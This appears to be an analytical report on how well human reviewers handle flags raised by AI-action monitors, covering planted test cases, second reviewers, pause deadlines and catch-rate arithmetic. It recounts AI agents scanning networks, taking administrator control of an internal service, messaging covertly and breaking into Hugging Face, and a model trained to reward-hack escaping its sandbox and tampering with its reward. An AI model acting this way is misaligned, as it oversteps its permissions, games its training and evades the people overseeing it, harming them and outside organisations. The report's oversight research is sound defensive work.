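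In AI monitoring, appeals would reveal even less. An engineer may complain if a reviewer upholds a flag on something the engineer had permitted. But nobody is likely to complain when a reviewer wrongly dismisses a flag, because the people harmed by the mistake usually don't know about it. Social media users who report a post can at least contest a decision to leave it up. On Facebook they did so for 1.9 million posts and similar content in the first half of 2025, and Meta removed about 10% of these after reviewing them again.

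### Workload and distress

Moderators' working conditions may also affect how well they judge. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. The settlement is evidence that the complaints were serious, but not that distressed moderators made more mistakes. It is reasonable to expect some effect, since people who dread what they might see have a reason to look away early. Meta now requires the firms that employ its moderators to provide psychological support.

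Automation is also changing the work. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, about 41% fewer than in October 2024, according to *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026). Software alone made 94.1% of its removals. Meta plans to let AI models handle more of the routine cases and keep people for the most sensitive and difficult ones. Moderators who see only difficult cases will probably disagree more and find the work more draining, even if they are as skilled as before.

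Reviewers of AI actions will face the same change as second filters improve. Most of what they read is code and commands, which is much less upsetting than violent videos, but people who review how users misuse a model may see similarly upsetting material. A company could compare how accurately reviewers judge test cases before and after long periods reviewing disturbing material, and rotate them if their accuracy falls.

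### Agreeing on the wrong answer

If two reviewers both believe the agent's claim that all 14 branches were merged, both will dismiss the flag, and their agreement will count as evidence for their shared standard even if the claim is false. People who took the same course and read the same AI-written summary are especially likely to make the same mistakes.

Software can then spread the error. Meta once added a political cartoon of Colombian police beating a man to a database of banned images, and its systems automatically removed every copy they found. According to The Verge Today, 215 people appealed and 98% won, yet Meta left the cartoon in the database until its Oversight Board, a semi-independent body that reviews its decisions, took up the case. Similarly, a monitor trained on reviewers' verdicts could learn to ignore whatever the reviewers wrongly dismissed, and the two would agree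 more and more closely. Facts from outside the review process, such as the state of the server or the user's own account, are a better test of a verdict than another opinion from someone with the same training.

Content moderators also have an easier question to answer in one respect, because many of their rules concern things that anyone can see. Appeals Centre Europe describes a case in which Facebook removed an artistic nude even though the photographer had blurred the nipples, as the rules required. That mistake was easy to establish. A reviewer deciding whether an agent deleted a colleague's work out of carelessness or malice has no comparable detail in the transcript to settle the question.

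A company can avoid much of this difficulty by asking reviewers factual questions, such as whether the agent deleted shared work, whether the user permitted the deletion, and whether the agent reported truthfully what it had done. A written rule can then turn the answers into a verdict, for example by upholding the flag whenever the agent deleted shared work without the user's permission. Reviewers can separately estimate the probability that the agent meant harm. Two reviewers who agreed on the facts would then both uphold the flag, even if one put that probability at 5% and the other at 40%.

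## Testing reviewers with planted cases

A rule to uphold every flag for an unauthorised deletion of shared work is useful only if reviewers notice the deletions, and a company can hardly tell from ordinary work whether they do. Under setting B in the earlier example, about seven flags a week concern harmful actions, but nobody knows which seven, and a flag that a reviewer dismisses usually stays dismissed. The company can test reviewers by planting its own cases among the real flags, unannounced, and checking how reviewers handle them.

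### How a planted case works

For a case like the 14 deleted branches, somebody outside the review team could edit the transcript of a real clean-up task so that the agent deletes a colleague's unfinished work. Experienced reviewers would then agree on the right verdict and the reason for it, as they would for an audit of moderators. The facts outside the transcript must also match the edited version, or the most careful reviewers will be the first to discover that the case is fake. A good reviewer will look at the server and ask the engineer, so the branches must be missing from a test copy of the code and the engineer must know about the test.

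The company feeds each planted case into the start of the pipeline along with the day's real traffic. The monitor may fail to flag it or the second filter may drop it, which is useful to know but doesn't test the reviewer. At the error rates in the first worked example, only 62 of every 100 planted cases would reach a person, so the company would need to plant about 97 to get 60 verdicts. If good cases are scarce, it can put some straight into the review queue with a real monitor score and summary attached.

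Software records the reviewer's verdict, their stated probability of harm and which parts of the transcript they opened. It promptly tells the reviewer that the case was planted and gives the correct answer.

When a reviewer upholds a flag, colleagues normally start an investigation, and they may stop an agent or undo its work. To prevent planted cases from triggering this response, a few people outside the review team should keep a list of them, and software should check every upheld flag against the list before alerting anyone else. The list also keeps planted cases out of the statistics on real misbehaviour. Reviewers should never decide for themselves that something is a test. In one of the 2026 cybersecurity incidents, Claude's reasoning repeatedly described real systems as a simulation, and a reviewer who knows that the company plants cases could make a similar mistake.

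### Fictional bombs in real luggage

Many airports already test their screeners this way, using Threat Image Projection (TIP). Maguire and Dunn evaluated it for the US Federal Aviation Administration on a scanner for checked baggage. TIP inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag's image again with the fictional threat removed. If not, staff inspect the bag further.

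Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million TIP tests taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. The odds of finding the smuggled item were nearly 1.5 times as high for each additional standard deviation in a screener's TIP score. An earlier study by other researchers found a moderate correlation in one dataset and none in another.

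Screeners found 79% of the smuggled items but a larger share of the fictional ones, so a TIP score of 90% doesn't mean that a screener would find 90% of real threats. The scores are more reliable for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats each would find.

It is less clear whether TIP makes screeners better. Airports hope it will, because it makes threats less rare and gives screeners feedback. In the laboratory experiment described earlier, test pictures with known answers did reduce misses. TIP scores at the European airport rose over the four years, but the study had no comparison group working without TIP, and the screeners may have learned to recognize the images. The airport had two libraries of about 1,000 images each, showing each threat from four angles, and replaced at least a tenth of the images every year. The average screener saw about 690 fictional threats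 a year, so within three years they would have seen as many images as the two libraries held at any one time.

Planted cases can also show how working conditions affect reviewers' performance. According to a newsletter from CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, TIP data showed that screeners' hit rate dropped by 2% after ten minutes when the workload was high, and then fell faster and faster. A company could compare its reviewers' results on planted cases in long and short queues.

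### Scores that reward the wrong habits

Some fictional threats look fake. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners judged about a third of one airport's TIP images unrealistic. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn that such images could undermine the method. A screener who learns to recognise badly inserted images will score well without getting better at finding bombs.

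Reviewers might recognize an edited transcript because it mentions an engineer nobody has heard of or a project with no history. Editors can remove some of these clues, but planting harmless cases made in the same way is more dependable. If half of the edited transcripts are harmless, reviewers who notice the editing still can't infer the right verdict from it.

TIP scores at the European airport also counted only hits. The system recorded how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, but many of these bags contained too much liquid or a laptop that should have been in a separate tray, so the researchers couldn't tell how many rejections were false alarms. The easiest way for screeners to raise their scores is therefore to reject more bags, and they have an incentive to do so. The EU prescribes extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners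 according to their scores.

A reviewer of AI actions could similarly improve their score by upholding more flags. This is easy to detect when hardly any live flags are for harmful actions, because the share of live flags the reviewer upholds is then close to their false positive rate.

Buser and colleagues warn that airport screeners who only ever see fictional threats may take the message that no fictional threat is present to mean that the bag is safe. A reviewer who upholds a flag and learns that it isn't a test might likewise relax just after finding something real. Covert tests help to prevent this at airports because the bag contains a knife even though the system reports no fictional threat. A company could get the same effect by occasionally waiting to tell reviewers that a case was a test until colleagues have begun to investigate it, provided somebody with the list of planted cases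 can stop them before they do anything drastic.

Simulated phishing tests have some of the same flaws. The employer sends staff a fake phishing email and counts how many click on the link. If the share falls from 20% to 10%, staff may have become more careful, or the second email may have been less convincing. Click counts also leave out the genuine emails that nervous employees delete. Reusing the same planted cases would make results easier to compare, but reviewers would remember them and might warn each other. A company could instead keep a few standard cases for reviewers who have never seen them and use new ones for everyone else.

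People may also try harder when they suspect a test. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, says that planted cases plausibly overstate how well reviewers detect real cases for this reason. The bias should shrink if reviewers can't tell which flags are tests, because they would then have to take the same care over every flag.

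### How many cases are enough

A perfect score on a few planted cases proves very little. If a reviewer misses a share m of harmful flags, the chance that they miss none of n planted cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 cases, this is close to 3 ÷ n. For a reviewer who gets two planted cases a week and misses none:

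| Planted cases | Miss rate still plausible | Time needed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 26% | 5 weeks |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15 weeks |
| 60 | 4.9% | 30 weeks |
| 100 | 3.0% | 50 weeks |
| 300 | 1.0% | 150 weeks |

After 30 weeks and 60 planted cases without a mistake, the reviewer could still be missing one harmful flag in 20. If they miss one of the 60, the plausible maximum miss rate rises to about 7.7%. By the end of the 30 weeks, the agents and the monitor will probably have changed, so the early results may no longer apply to the current job.

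Ranking reviewers takes even more cases. Buser and colleagues measured the reliability of TIP scores, which is the share of the variation between screeners' scores that reflects real differences rather than luck. In the first six months of the study, each screener had to see 93 fictional threats for the scores to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. In the last six months, the number rose to 189 because most screeners were by then finding nearly every threat, so their scores differed little. Buser and colleagues suggest replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

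When scores have consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8. Reaching 0.8 took between 159 and 324 fictional threats. At two planted cases a week, a reviewer would need about one and a half to three years to see that many. The numbers for transcripts could be quite different, but a company that gives bonuses based on a few months of planted cases would mostly be rewarding luck.

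Pooling the team's results is much faster. Six reviewers who each get two planted cases a week will judge 60 in five weeks. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) also recommends combining data, along with using a large library of threats that represents what screeners need to detect. But the pooled result measures only the team's average. If nobody misses any of the 60 cases, the average miss rate is probably below 5%. Each person has judged only ten, though, and the table shows that one of them could still be missing a quarter of harmful flags.

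The 60 cases should also differ from one another. If all six reviewers judge the same ten transcripts, the company gets 60 verdicts but learns about only ten ways for an agent to go wrong.

Testing with planted cases is harder when the review queue is small. The European airport aimed to put fictional threats into 2.9% of bags. At that rate, the 50 or so transcripts that Anthropic's researchers read each week would include only one or two planted cases, and the whole team would need about 41 weeks to reach 60. Adding ten cases a week would take six weeks, but would make harmful actions seem much more common than they are. That distortion is acceptable in a short test, particularly if reviewers have been dismissing too many flags, because it should make them more willing to uphold one.

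### Rereading dismissed and unflagged actions

Planted cases can't show what reviewers are missing in real traffic, so a second person has to reread some of the flags that reviewers dismissed, preferably mixed with new flags so that the second person doesn't know which ones were dismissed.

Rereading a random sample of dismissals finds few wrong ones. Suppose reviewers under setting B wrongly dismiss two harmful flags a week, among about 1,000 dismissals. A colleague who rereads 50 at random each week will find a harmful one about every ten weeks, and may well dismiss it again. It is more productive to reread half of the dismissals that the first reviewer thought at least 10% likely to be harmful, and one in 50 of the rest. To estimate the total number of wrong dismissals, the company would count each one found in the first group as two and each one found in the second as 50. The estimate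 will be rough, because a single wrong dismissal found in the second group adds 50 to it.

Unflagged actions need checking too, since nobody has looked at them. In April 2026 Anthropic said its researchers had spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and automated behaviour tests. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts by random sampling, text searches or other methods that did not depend on a model's score, and found few important problems that the models had missed. This is mildly reassuring about common problems but not rare ones.

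Searching for a particular kind of incident can work much better. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar describes an intrusion in April 2026 that went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar's office complains that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Companies could search their old unflagged transcripts whenever another company reports a new kind of failure.

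### What companies have published

GovAI concluded in 2026 that outsiders can't judge how well offline monitoring works from what Anthropic and OpenAI have made public. Companies report how often their monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks reach a person or what the person then does. GovAI made five recommendations, and some partial figures are available for three of them:

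| GovAI's recommendation | Nearest published figure |
|---|---|
| Report the share of model outputs monitored, for each type of deployment | OpenAI: less than 0.1% of traffic unmonitored |
| Report the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review | Anthropic: four out of five in one test |
| Report the share of those that reviewers escalate | None |
| Report the time between an attack and its detection | OpenAI: 15 minutes in one real incident |
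| Make synthetic attacks resemble plausible real ones | Not a reporting requirement |

All three figures have serious limits. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from GovAI, points out that the monitors that read the reasoning of OpenAI's models did not run on the tests during which those models broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic's figure of four out of five covers only one of its two monitors, and the company regularly changes the filters behind both without checking how many real problems the new versions discard. The 15-minute figure comes from an incident that OpenAI's monitor caught, so it doesn't cover incidents that the monitor missed.

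Pistillo and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that no company had run, or at least publicly shared, a test of its human reviewers comparable to the tests of its monitors. In its August *Risk Report*, which they quote, Anthropic acknowledges that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its summarisation and human review steps. OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring, but its published account did not mention escalation or review.

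Testing human reviewers with planted cases seems technically feasible, since Apollo Research has already inserted failures into real agent transcripts to test automated reviewers at both Anthropic and OpenAI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes a similar proposal, "oversight red-teaming", as also concentrating on automated systems. Other industries require such tests. American clinical laboratories, for instance, must process samples whose results the regulator knows but they don't, alongside real patients' samples, or face sanctions.

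Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report the share of planted flaws that get past both monitors and reviewers. GovAI's separate figures would be more useful for fixing the system, because readers can't tell from a combined figure whether monitors missed the flaws or reviewers dismissed them. Charnock and colleagues suggest that independent evaluators working inside a company could examine this stage, which would also make it harder for the company to choose flattering cases.

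### Known failures and new ones

The main objection to planted cases is that people can plant only what they can imagine. A reviewer who catches every reckless deletion may still miss a kind of sabotage nobody has seen before. Tests of automated monitors have the same problem, because the measured miss rate depends on which synthetic attacks the evaluators choose. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026) makes this point in its title. In April, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged 96% of one set of test conversations but only 72% of another set of synthetic items, partly because it had only a single response to judge in the second set instead of a whole conversation.

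The objection is right that a company whose reviewers uphold 95% of planted cases shouldn't tell the public that they would uphold 95% of real sabotage. Screeners at the European airport did worse with real knives and guns than with fictional ones, even though both came from the same familiar categories. Reviewers would probably do even worse with new kinds of sabotage.

A bad score is still informative, even though planted cases cover only failures the company already knows about. Reviewers who miss a third of those are unlikely to do better with unfamiliar ones. Planted cases can also show whether a new display helps, or whether performance has dropped since last year, even if every score is somewhat too high.

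A company can estimate part of the gap by asking outsiders to write kinds of cases that its reviewers have never practised. If reviewers uphold 90% of the familiar cases and 60% of the unfamiliar ones, 60% is the better guide to how they would handle something new. Even that may be too optimistic, because outsiders can only write cases about failures they have thought of. Each kind of case can serve this purpose only once per reviewer, because it is no longer unfamiliar after the software reveals the answer.

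## Dismissals, second opinions and the power to stop an agent

Planted cases can show that reviewers recognise a harmful action, but recognising it does not prevent harm if someone then closes the flag or lets the agent continue. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both described warnings that failed this way.

Anthropic's case concerned its training environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scores. A flawed environment lets the model earn the score by cheating or gives it no honest way to earn it. By spring 2026 Anthropic was building environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to rule on every one that its monitors flagged. In April it froze all changes for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs. Reviewers had also dismissed some correct flags, which kept flawed environments in training,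 though Anthropic does not say how many.

In a separate experiment, which tested an extreme case, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulated tests, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. Anthropic's public models did nothing as severe in the same cybersecurity simulations. A few flawed environments among many sound ones would presumably do much less harm, but if a reviewer wrongly dismisses a flawed environment, the model continues to be rewarded for cheating every time it trains there.

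### The alert of 27 June

On 27 June 2026 a security tool at OpenAI detected a scan of the company's research network for ports, the points where computers accept connections. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, responders traced the scan to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. They also found that the agents were using an internal software service to leave each other messages and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

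A week later the agents' activity knocked the service out. This time responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The report's timeline dates the takeover to 26 June, the day before the first alert. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the route the agents had used and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face.

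In hindsight, the decision of 27 June may look worse than it was. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than OpenAI, which conceded only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The staff on call knew that agents in a hacking test were doing some hacking inside the company's own network. The report doesn't suggest that they knew about the administrator access, and it doesn't give their reasons or the number of similar alerts that had turned out to be harmless.

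In late May, another team had seen agents reach the internet without permission. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board that the June responders had already identified. Stopping the test in June might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI interrupted the tests and rebuilt the service after the July outage, but the agents were back on the internet a day after the restart.

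Some criticism is fair even without hindsight. The responders had established that agents were communicating through a channel nobody had given them. Knowing which test the agents came from explained the scan but did not make it permissible. Three groups of people each had part of the information, so the company could miss the pattern even if none of them was careless. A fair way to judge the on-call decision would be to give other reviewers the file as it stood on 27 June, mixed with alerts that proved harmless, and count how many would stop the test.

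### What a dismissal must show

Anthropic says it is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag, but it has not said what the new criteria are. A good minimum would be to require reviewers to state why the action was acceptable and point to the evidence. For the 14 deleted branches, a reviewer could write "routine clean-up" without opening the transcript. A colleague could verify a more specific reason in a minute or two, such as "The agent checked that all 14 were merged, and the user confirmed that they meant the branches on the server."

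Reviewers also need to know which reasons justify dismissing a flag. They can dismiss it if the monitor misread a command and the action never happened, or if someone with the authority to allow the action had done so. If an unauthorised action did no damage, the flag is less urgent but still correct. Under this rule, the alert of 27 June would have stayed open even if the test had continued.

A reviewer who can't find out what happened needs a way to leave the flag unresolved. If the only choices are to uphold or dismiss, reviewers will tend to dismiss doubtful cases because that creates less work. Unresolved flags can pile up, so each needs a named person to follow up and a date to do it by. Searching these flags can also reveal related incidents. The May sightings, the June alert and the July outage all involved the same internal service, and a list of open flags sorted by service might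 have shown the connection.

### Who may dismiss a flag

Anthropic expects its monitoring to become more precise as it works more closely with the owners of its training environments. Owners know things that a reviewer would take hours to discover, such as why a task has an odd scoring rule. But they also have to fix the problem behind any flag a reviewer upholds, perhaps while a training run is on hold. This conflict of interest is a risk, though Anthropic does not say that owners made the mistaken dismissals. The simplest precaution is to let owners supply facts and have somebody else close the flag. Likewise, a researcher whose deadline depends on finishing a test should not be the only person deciding whether it continues.

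Requiring an outsider for every flag would be slow. One reviewer could be enough for an edit that the engineer can undo in a minute, while a flag about stolen passwords or tampering with safety research might need a second signature before anyone dismisses it. The company should decide in advance which flags need a second signature, because otherwise a reviewer who wants to close a flag could decide that it was minor.

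Reviewers also need a way to escalate a concern when a colleague overrules them. Under rules OpenAI announced in September 2026, any employee can send a suspected incident to the safety and alignment teams (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). An employee who thinks the company should disclose an incident but is overruled can take the matter to senior leadership. OpenAI promises to publish incidents that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases take longer.

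These rules govern what the public learns, so they are far too slow to protect anyone from an agent that is still running. Only six days passed between the restart of OpenAI's tests and the end of the Hugging Face break-in. A reviewer who wants to halt an agent and is overruled needs to reach a senior person within minutes.

### Deadlines and default pauses

After the incident, OpenAI set a goal for its internal monitoring to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light. The most severe alerts, such as those for breaches of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and the people paged may end the experiment. OpenAI now also expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive.

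An agent could therefore keep running for an hour if staff used both limits in full. That would have been too slow to stop the agents from sharing stolen Hugging Face credentials with one another on 11 July, which they did within 26 minutes of first extracting them. They first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers more than 11 hours after the theft, so staff would have had ample time to pause them before that. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. A new incident would be a harder test, because OpenAI had already used what it learned from this one to improve its monitoring.

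The more important change is to the burden of proof. On 27 June the test continued because the staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule they could have continued only with conclusive evidence that the flag was false, and an explanation of where the scan came from would not have met that standard.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI* describes the pause as automatic, but the technical report leaves it to the people on call, so no pause happens if nobody answers the page. When OpenAI published the report in August, it was still working on software to end evaluations if paged staff do not respond "within a short period of time", which it did not define. Such software matters most at night and during a large incident, when the people on call may already be busy with another alert.

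Staff who know that a default pause will annoy their colleagues may declare a false positive just before the deadline to avoid the pause. A company could check whether dismissals cluster at that point and reread those first.

An organization that lets staff pause agents should expect most pauses to prove unnecessary. Suppose an incident would do 1,000 times as much harm as a pause, and pausing would prevent half of such incidents. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real incident is above 0.2%, because 0.2% × 50% × 1,000 equals one. At that threshold, staff could pause 500 times for each real incident and still be making reasonable decisions. The calculation changes if pauses become so common that research stalls, or if freezing an agent halfway through a task does damage of its own. In the second case, it may be safer to cut off the agent's network access and let it finish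 locally.

Stopping an agent therefore requires much less evidence than upholding a flag. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page of developer documentation, describes a monitor that can stop a conversation over a potential problem. In that system, a flag means only that the agent's actions need review. A responder can pause the agent first and leave the verdict to someone with more time.

### Stopping everything, and starting again

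The power to stop an agent is of limited use if nobody knows where its copies are running. OpenAI began to stop the ExploitGym tests soon after another alert on 19 July. By 23 July staff had reported that every workload involving the main model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still running. OpenAI is now building a tool that can find and stop evaluations across the company by type of task or agent.

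Restarting an agent deserves as much care as stopping it. In July OpenAI fixed the weakness it had found and resumed testing two days after taking the service offline, although the people in charge still did not know how the agents had been communicating. Its new response plan will specify who may pause or end an activity and who may approve restarting it. Anthropic was stricter with its training environments, requiring every repaired one to pass a new certification before it could be used in another training run. An equivalent rule for agents would require someone other than the owner to confirm that the known weakness is fixed and that the investigation has explained everything the agent did.

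### What a second reviewer adds

Second reviewers offer some protection against mistaken dismissals. Suppose two reviewers each miss 40% of harmful flags, and the company upholds a flag if either objects. If their misses are independent, both will miss 16% of harmful flags (0.4 × 0.4).

Real misses are unlikely to be independent, because some flags are hard for everybody. If m is each reviewer's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if both always miss the same flags), then:

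share missed by both = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

With a correlation of 0.5, this gives 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24, or 28%. Half of the improvement has gone.

The second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each reviewer upholds a share f of harmless flags, and their false alarms have the same correlation ρ, then:

share upheld by at least one = f + (1 − ρ) × f × (1 − f)

For reviewers who each uphold 20% of harmless flags, the possible rules compare as follows:

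| | Harmful flags missed | Harmless flags upheld |
|---|---:|---:|
| One reviewer | 40% | 20% |
| Either objection suffices, independent | 16% | 36% |
| Either objection suffices, correlation 0.5 | 28% | 28% |
| Both must object, independent | 64% | 4% |
| Both must object, correlation 0.5 | 52% | 12% |

A company that mainly fears missed sabotage would do better to uphold a flag when either reviewer objects to the action than to require both to object. In the first worked example, 62 of the 504 flagged actions were harmful. Under this rule, adding a second reviewer whose correlation with the first is 0.5 would catch about seven more of those 62, but would also uphold about 35 more flags on harmless actions.

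A company could get most of that benefit by asking one reviewer to uphold flags more readily. The single reviewer in the table has a d′ of about 1.1. If they upheld 28% of harmless flags, they would miss about 30% of the harmful ones, which is nearly as good as the correlated pair and takes half the reading. Two independent reviewers have a clearer advantage, because they miss 16% of harmful flags, while one reviewer with the same false alarm rate of 36% would miss about 23%.

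A second reviewer therefore helps much more if the two reviewers tend to miss different things. A control researcher and an engineer from another team are a better pair than two control researchers. Planted cases can show how much two reviewers' misses overlap. If each person misses 24 of 60 harmful cases and both miss 17 of them, the correlation between their misses is about 0.5, although an estimate from 60 cases is rough.

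### Double reading in practice

The most experience with second readers comes from breast screening. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips et al., 2018) examined a year of records for 805,206 women in England. The first reader wanted to call back 4.8% of the women, and at least one of the two readers wanted to call back 6.2%. Disagreements went to further review, called arbitration, after which the final share was 4.1%. The second reader alone had spotted 627, or about 9%, of the 7,055 cancers that screening found.

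So arbitration removed more callbacks than the second reader had added, and the programme still found more cancers than the first reader alone would have. The figures leave out any cancers that arbitration wrongly dismissed. The extra cancers were smaller on average, so finding them may have mattered less than finding the others. In AI monitoring, the correlated pair in the table would disagree on about 86 of the 504 flags, and roughly 15 of those 86 would be harmful. An arbiter could spend much longer on each disagreement than a reviewer can spend on each flag in the full queue, but would have to avoid dismissing the 15 harmful ones.

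A Dutch study of 87,487 screening mammograms tested what happens when the second reader knows the first reader's verdict (Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues, 2015, *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading*). The programme alternated each month between hiding the first verdict and showing it, and called a woman back if either reader recommended it. Screening caught 83% of the cancers that came to light within two years when the verdict was hidden, compared with 76% when it was visible. Hiding the verdict also raised the share of women called back from 2.8% to 3.3%.

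Some of this may be due to a lower threshold, since false alarms rose along with detections. But a company that pays for a second opinion presumably wants the objections that a second reader would raise unprompted. When either reviewer's objection is enough, the second reviewer could save time by skipping the flags the first has upheld and reading only the 378 or so dismissals. The finding complicates this approach, because the second reviewer would know that a colleague had dismissed every flag they read. Mixing in some upheld flags would hide this and add only a little more work.

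Hospitals often have two nurses check a drug before giving it to a child. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook, Li and colleagues report observations of 5,140 doses at a children's hospital, where the rules required a double check for 3,563 of them. Nurses nearly always did the required check, but only 36 checks were independent. In most of the others, one nurse shared information that could influence the other's answer, such as the dose they had worked out. Among doses that required a check, those that got one did not have a significantly lower error rate than those with an incomplete check or none.

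Thirty-six independent checks are too few to tell whether such checks are useful, but the finding shows how easily a second check becomes a formality. When double-checking was optional, the doses that nurses chose to check had fewer errors, perhaps because those nurses had a reason to check or were more careful in general.

A second person can even make the first less careful, because each assumes that the other will catch any mistake. Skitka's follow-up experiment with the flight simulator, described earlier, tested both two-person crews and people working alone. The crews were just as likely as individuals to miss events that the automated aid had failed to announce and to follow its wrong instructions. People may have relaxed because they had a partner, or both may have trusted the same aid.

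A second check can lose its benefit if reviewers become even moderately less careful because of it. If knowing about the check raised each reviewer's miss rate from 40% to 53%, two reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 would together miss about 41% of harmful flags, slightly more than one careful reviewer. A company can reduce this risk by sending only some dismissals to a second reviewer and not telling the first reviewer which ones. Each reviewer then has to treat every dismissal as final, because most will be.

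## How reviewer quality changes the safety of the whole system

A second reviewer can make the first less careful, and a better monitor can have a similar effect. If it flags more harmful actions but buries them among many more harmless ones, reviewers may dismiss so many that the company ends up catching fewer. The *system catch rate* takes both stages into account. It is the share of harmful actions that the monitor flags and a reviewer then upholds:

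system catch rate = monitor recall × reviewer recall

Take the earlier week of 1,000,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. Suppose reviewers uphold 50% of harmful flags under the heavy load of setting A, and 80% under the lighter load of setting B:

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Monitor recall | 90% | 70% |
| Reviewer recall (assumed) | 50% | 80% |
| System catch rate | 45% | 56% |
| Harmful actions caught | 4.5 of 10 | 5.6 of 10 |
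| Harmless flags upheld | about 465 | about 200 |

Setting A flags two more harmful actions than setting B, but the company catches about one fewer under A. It would catch more under A than under B only if A's reviewers upheld more than about 62% of the flags on harmful actions (56 ÷ 90 ≈ 0.62).

The two reviewer figures are assumptions, since no company has published how its reviewers perform under different loads, but a gap of this size is possible. The last row of the table assumes that reviewers have a d′ of 1.68 under both settings. Their recall then falls from 80% to 50% if their threshold rises by 0.84 standard deviations. The thresholds of Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers rose by about that much when the share of pictures with a tool fell from 50% to 2%. Harmful flags are nearly eight times rarer under A than under B, but very rare under both, and nobody knows how much higher the threshold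 would be under A. If the company gave A's queue to the two reviewers who can handle B's, they would have about 30 seconds per flag.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a floor of 20%. With that limit set at 25 reviews, sending the reviewer all 125 test actions let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only 64% of the actions let 42% through. Turan notes that this result follows from the assumed decline. The mammogram readers in England kept finding cancers at the same rate for far more than 25 cases, so real reviewers may tire much more slowly.

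The formula also shows where an improvement would help most. Under A, ten more points of reviewer recall would add nine points to the catch rate, because reviewers see 90% of the harmful actions. Ten more points of monitor recall would add only five, because reviewers would dismiss half of the extra harmful flags. An improvement at one stage only helps with harmful actions that the other stage handles correctly, so the same gain adds more at the weaker stage. Under B the monitor is the weaker stage, so ten more points of monitor recall would add eight points, compared with seven for the same gain in reviewer recall. The time required could still change the decision, since lowering a monitor's threshold takes a minute and training reviewers may take months.

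### Coverage, capacity and delay

So far the monitor has seen every action, somebody has opened every flag, and every verdict has come in time. Without those assumptions, the formula needs three more factors. Here is setting B again, with made-up figures for each:

| What has to happen | How often | Harmful actions remaining, of 10 |
|---|---:|---:|
| The monitor covers the action | 95% | 9.5 |
| The monitor flags it | 70% | 6.7 |
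| Somebody opens the flag | 90% | 6.0 |
| The reviewer upholds it | 80% | 4.8 |
| The verdict comes before the damage | 75% | 3.6 |

Together, the three new figures reduce the number of harmful actions stopped from 5.6 to 3.6, though none of them looks alarming on its own. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) includes another factor in its model of AI audits, the chance that an auditor who finds a fault reports it. It sets this chance between 60% and 100%, depending on how independent the auditor is.

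*Coverage* has to mean the share of harmful actions that the monitor checks, which may be much lower than the share of traffic it checks. If a company monitors 99% of its traffic but three of the ten harmful actions happen in the other 1%, its coverage is 70%. Published figures don't include this share of harmful actions. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic's assessment covers only its most-used internal platform, and that OpenAI says it monitors "most" deployment settings.

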